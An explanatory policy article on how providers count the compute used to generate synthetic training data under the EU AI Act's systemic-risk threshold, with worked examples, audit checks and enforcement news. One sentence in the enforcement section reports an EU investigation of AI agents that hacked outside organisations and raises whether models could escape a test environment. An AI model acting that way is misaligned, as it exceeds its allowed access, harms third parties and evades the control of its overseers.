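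Providers of models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The European Commission recognises that some information about these models' training data may be missing or unreasonably hard to recover, but providers must disclose and justify such gaps in the public summary and their copyright policy. The Commission offers no similar allowance for a new model trained on an old synthetic dataset whose logs no longer exist, so its provider has to estimate the compute behind that dataset.

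### One line for each batch

A provider could link data to compute in a simple internal table with one row for each generation batch. In this invented example, three private batches supply the 3 trillion synthetic tokens for the 100-billion-parameter model.

| Batch | Generator's active parameters | Tokens read and written | Tokens kept | Method | Compute (FLOP) | Uncertainty | Allocation rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
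| Rephrased web pages | 3 billion | 8 trillion | 2 trillion | Token log | 4.8 × 10^22 | 5% either way | Full amount; no other model uses it |
| Maths solutions | 70 billion | 2.3 trillion | 0.4 trillion | Token log | 3.2 × 10^23 | 5% either way | Full amount for each of two models |
| Bought conversations | Undisclosed, assumed to be 100 billion | Assumed to be 1.5 trillion | 0.6 trillion | Estimate from price | 3 × 10^23 | 1 × 10^23 to 9 × 10^23 | Full amount; supplier's other customers ignored |

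The counts of tokens read and written include prompts, hidden reasoning and rejected text. The number of tokens kept doesn't affect the EU total when one model uses the whole dataset, but it lets a reviewer compare the table with the training data. If the batches add up to 3 trillion kept tokens and the training records show 5 trillion unique synthetic tokens, a batch is missing. Each line should also include the date, the computing job's identifier, and whether the text is public or came from an experiment.

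A developer that already logs its jobs could keep this table with little extra work. Hugging Face could have described the final FinePhrase run in four rows, one for each prompt, and its experiments in about 90 more. The provider would normally keep the table private and show it to the AI Office on request, which would protect details such as the choice of generator.

Casper and colleagues propose a broader report that covers data curation, pre-training, fine-tuning and testing. For each activity, a developer would describe the purpose and explain any use of open resources, any claim that the work only reduced risk, and any estimates. It would also show its calculation and the resulting compute and cost. They compare the report to the records that companies send to financial regulators, which help officials spot problems and encourage companies to be careful.

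The batch table covers only generation, but it contains the quantities a reviewer needs to repeat the calculation. A provider could use it as the calculation part of the broader report. Adding Casper and colleagues' cost figure for bought data would also help, since an invoice is exact even when the supplier's compute is unknown. They acknowledge that detailed reports create work for companies and pose a security risk, because regulators would hold sensitive information.

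### Where precision matters

In the example, generation takes about 6.7 × 10^23 FLOP and brings the model's total to 9.67 × 10^24, just under the threshold. If every estimate is at the top of its range, the total is 1.03 × 10^25. Almost all of the increase comes from the bought conversations. Doubling the figure for the rephrased web pages would add only 0.5% to the total, so the developer should focus on getting a better figure from the conversations' supplier.

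The provider should also check its estimate of the compute for the training run. A 6% error in that estimate would be 5.4 × 10^23 FLOP, more than the compute for the maths solutions. The simple formula of 6 × parameters × tokens may not be accurate enough close to the threshold.

An upper limit on a model's compute is enough when the model is far below the threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Arcee AI's Trinity Large took about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and generating its synthetic data took over a million H100 hours. A million hours at full speed in a 16-bit format come to 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP. If the chips used a faster 8-bit format, the limit is 7.1 × 10^24, because an 8-bit operation counts the same as a 16-bit one. Adding the training compute to this higher limit gives 8.4 × 10^24, which is still below the threshold. On these figures, Arcee wouldn't need to know how busy the chips were or how much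 text a filter rejected, unless other work on the model took more than the remaining 1.6 × 10^24.

Providers also don't need a highly precise estimate of generation compute when training alone puts a model well above the threshold. If generation had added 10^24 FLOP to Llama 3.1 405B's 4 × 10^25 and Meta had overestimated that addition by a factor of two, the total would have been about 2.4% too high.

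### Companies that modify a model

A company that modifies someone else's model also needs to know how much compute was used to train the original. The company becomes a provider itself if its modification uses more than a third of that amount. The European Commission chose a relative limit because training on the same new data takes more compute for a larger model.

Suppose a systemic-risk model took 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Another company trains it further with 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP and uses 6 × 10^23 to generate private data for the modification. Its total of 4.2 × 10^24 is more than a third of the original model's compute (4.0 × 10^24), so the company becomes a provider. It then has to notify the Commission and take on the duties for systemic-risk models.

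If the original model is outside the systemic-risk class, the compute used to generate synthetic data apparently doesn't count toward the limit. For an original model that took 6 × 10^23 FLOP, the limit is a third of that, or 2.0 × 10^23. A company that uses 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP for further training and 3 × 10^22 for generation would stay below it, even though the total is 2.1 × 10^23. A company that passes the limit has to document only its own changes and the data it used for them.

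If the modifier doesn't know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it, the Commission substitutes a limit of a third of the relevant threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for systemic-risk models and 3.3 × 10^22 for others. For a model as large as Llama 3.1 405B, the substitute is about a quarter of the normal limit. Providers that publish their training compute therefore help companies that build on their models, because those companies can use the normal limit. The Commission expects few modifications to exceed the limit at present and regards the rule as mainly for the future.

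The one-third rule doesn't apply to a provider's own updates. In the April 2025 draft, the AI Office would have treated some of these updates as distinct models, using a threshold of roughly 3 × 10^24 FLOP for systemic-risk duties. The final guidelines keep them within the original model, so a provider maintains one running total of compute.

### Comparing tokens with chip-hours

A regulator can test a generation record by comparing the operations calculated from tokens with the most that the chips could have performed. The ratio is the implied utilisation:

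U = (2 × P × T) / (N × L × H)

As in the earlier formulas, P and T describe the generator and its tokens, and N, L and H describe the chips.

According to the token log, the maths solutions in the example took 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP. If the job records show 600,000 H100 hours, the implied utilisation is about 15%, which is plausible for generation. With 50,000 hours it would be about 180%, which is impossible in a 16-bit format and unlikely even in an 8-bit one. With 6 million hours it would be 1.5%, and the regulator should ask whether the log leaves out rejected text or hidden reasoning.

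This comparison catches large errors but not small ones, because utilisation varies widely between generation jobs. A provider could miss half the tokens and still report a believable 8% utilisation. Both sets of numbers also come from the provider, so an entire job could be missing from both. Checking a few batches in detail would help. An inspector could choose them at random, look up the original job logs, and have the provider run the generator briefly to measure how many tokens it produces per second.

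The European Commission can demand access to a model to evaluate it, but the Commission can't tell from the model's answers how many drafts a generator wrote for its training data.

### What cloud companies can see

Cloud companies have an independent record of how many chips a customer rented and for how long, but it is harder to tell what the customer used them for.

Large training runs tend to be recognisable because thousands of chips work on one model for weeks and constantly exchange parameter updates. To generate synthetic data, a developer can run many copies of a generator, each on a few chips, and the copies don't have to communicate with one another.

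Generating synthetic training data works in much the same way as running a chatbot service. In both cases, a finished model reads prompts and writes text using only forward passes, and a developer may use the same model and chips for both. If usage data shows a million chip-hours of this work, a regulator cannot tell from it how many went into generating training data.

Some clues could help regulators tell generating training data apart from serving customers. Chatbot use rises and falls during the day, and the answers leave the data centre, while a generation job can run steadily and save its output to storage. But business customers also send large jobs that can wait until chips are free, and these look very similar to generation. Some developers also own their data centres, so no outside cloud company has a record of the work.

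Cloud data is therefore most useful as an upper limit. If a provider reports more chip-hours for training and generation than it rented or owned, something is wrong. If it reports far fewer, the regulator can ask how the remaining chip-hours were used, and the provider can answer with its job records and the number of tokens it served to users.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The European Commission says the AI Office prefers to assess compliance through technical discussions with providers, and it planned to continue them after its enforcement powers began on 2 August. The Commission can now also demand information, require changes, restrict or withdraw a model, and impose fines.

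The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of systemic-risk models also got questions about their stricter duties. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, concludes that the AI Office now expects companies to have checked whether their models meet the criteria for each class. For a model near 10^25 FLOP, that check includes generation compute.

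The publicly known questions are about other topics. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the Commission had asked about protecting models from theft, access for outside evaluators, and monitoring after release. The Commission also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules. Some of these companies had not published the training-data summary, and many of the published summaries contained little information.

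By October, the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations (Euronews, *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). The case raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape a test environment, and has no evident connection to counting compute.

No public case so far shows how the AI Office would treat a disputed figure for generation compute. *Article 52* requires the European Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models, but none seems to be available yet. Such a list would identify the models but might not show how their providers counted compute.

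The AI Office probably has too few people to examine generation logs routinely. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff shortly before enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* gives a similar figure for everyone in the office who works on AI safety. It therefore makes sense for the office to concentrate on models whose status could change. Insiders may also help. An engineer who ran a large generation job would know if it was missing from the total, and Mätzler notes that the AI Office has opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

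### Company-wide thresholds

A law could avoid dividing compute among datasets and models by setting a threshold for the whole company. Casper and colleagues suggest that policymakers may want to regulate developers or model families, because closely related models often behave alike and separate duties for each could be redundant. They don't work out how this would operate.

If the threshold were a company's total compute in a year, the compute behind a shared dataset would count once, and nobody would need to decide whether a rejected batch was a failed experiment. But the law would have to specify whether to include the compute used to serve customers. Including it would cover companies with popular but weak models. To exclude it, someone would have to separate the compute used to generate data from the compute used to serve customers, which is easier than dividing generation among datasets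 but still depends on the company's own records.

Total spending is easier to audit, because companies already keep accounts and invoices. It would also give generation more weight than a count of operations does. Suppose an H100 costs $2 an hour and runs at 40% of its peak in training and 10% in generation. Training the 100-billion-parameter model with 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP would cost about $12.6 million, and generating its data with 1.68 × 10^24 FLOP would cost about $9.4 million. Generation would then account for 43% of the combined cost but 16% of the operations.

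Casper and colleagues recommend separate thresholds for cost and compute, either of which would trigger the rules. Each would cover some projects that the other misses, because human-written data can be expensive but takes no compute, while generated data is cheap but takes a lot. However, their cost threshold applies to a development project, so a provider would still have to divide shared costs among projects.

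A company-wide threshold can miss a small company with one very capable model and cover a large company whose models are unremarkable. California's SB 53 combines a company threshold with a model threshold by applying its strictest duties only to developers that have trained a model above the compute threshold and have annual revenue of more than $500 million. The EU could not switch to a company-wide threshold through guidelines, because Article 51 classifies models. Even with such a threshold, the AI Office would still need to know which of a company's models to examine.

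### Capability tests

Testing what a model can do requires no information about its training data. In April 2025, the AI Office considered benchmarks "too immature" to be reliable criteria for deciding which models are general-purpose. The European Commission left open using them for that purpose later, and it can add benchmarks to the criteria for systemic risk through a delegated act. Its research centre has since published six reports related to regulating general-purpose models, according to MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation*.

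Relying on tests alone would give up most of the early warning that a compute count provides. A provider could forecast a model's scores from smaller models, but a forecast is less certain than a compute budget. The threshold score would also need regular updates, because the Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. A score that puts a model in the systemic-risk class one year might be ordinary the next.

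The Commission already considers evidence of a model's capabilities after the compute count. A provider that notifies the Commission can include actual or forecast benchmark results to show that its model is not among the most advanced, but the provider bears the burden of proof. The Commission will also consider how far the compute total is above the threshold. For a model that passes 10^25 FLOP only because of generation compute, good test evidence could matter more than a more precise count. The Commission strongly advises providers to include details of how they selected and processed their data, and the batch table would help supply those details.
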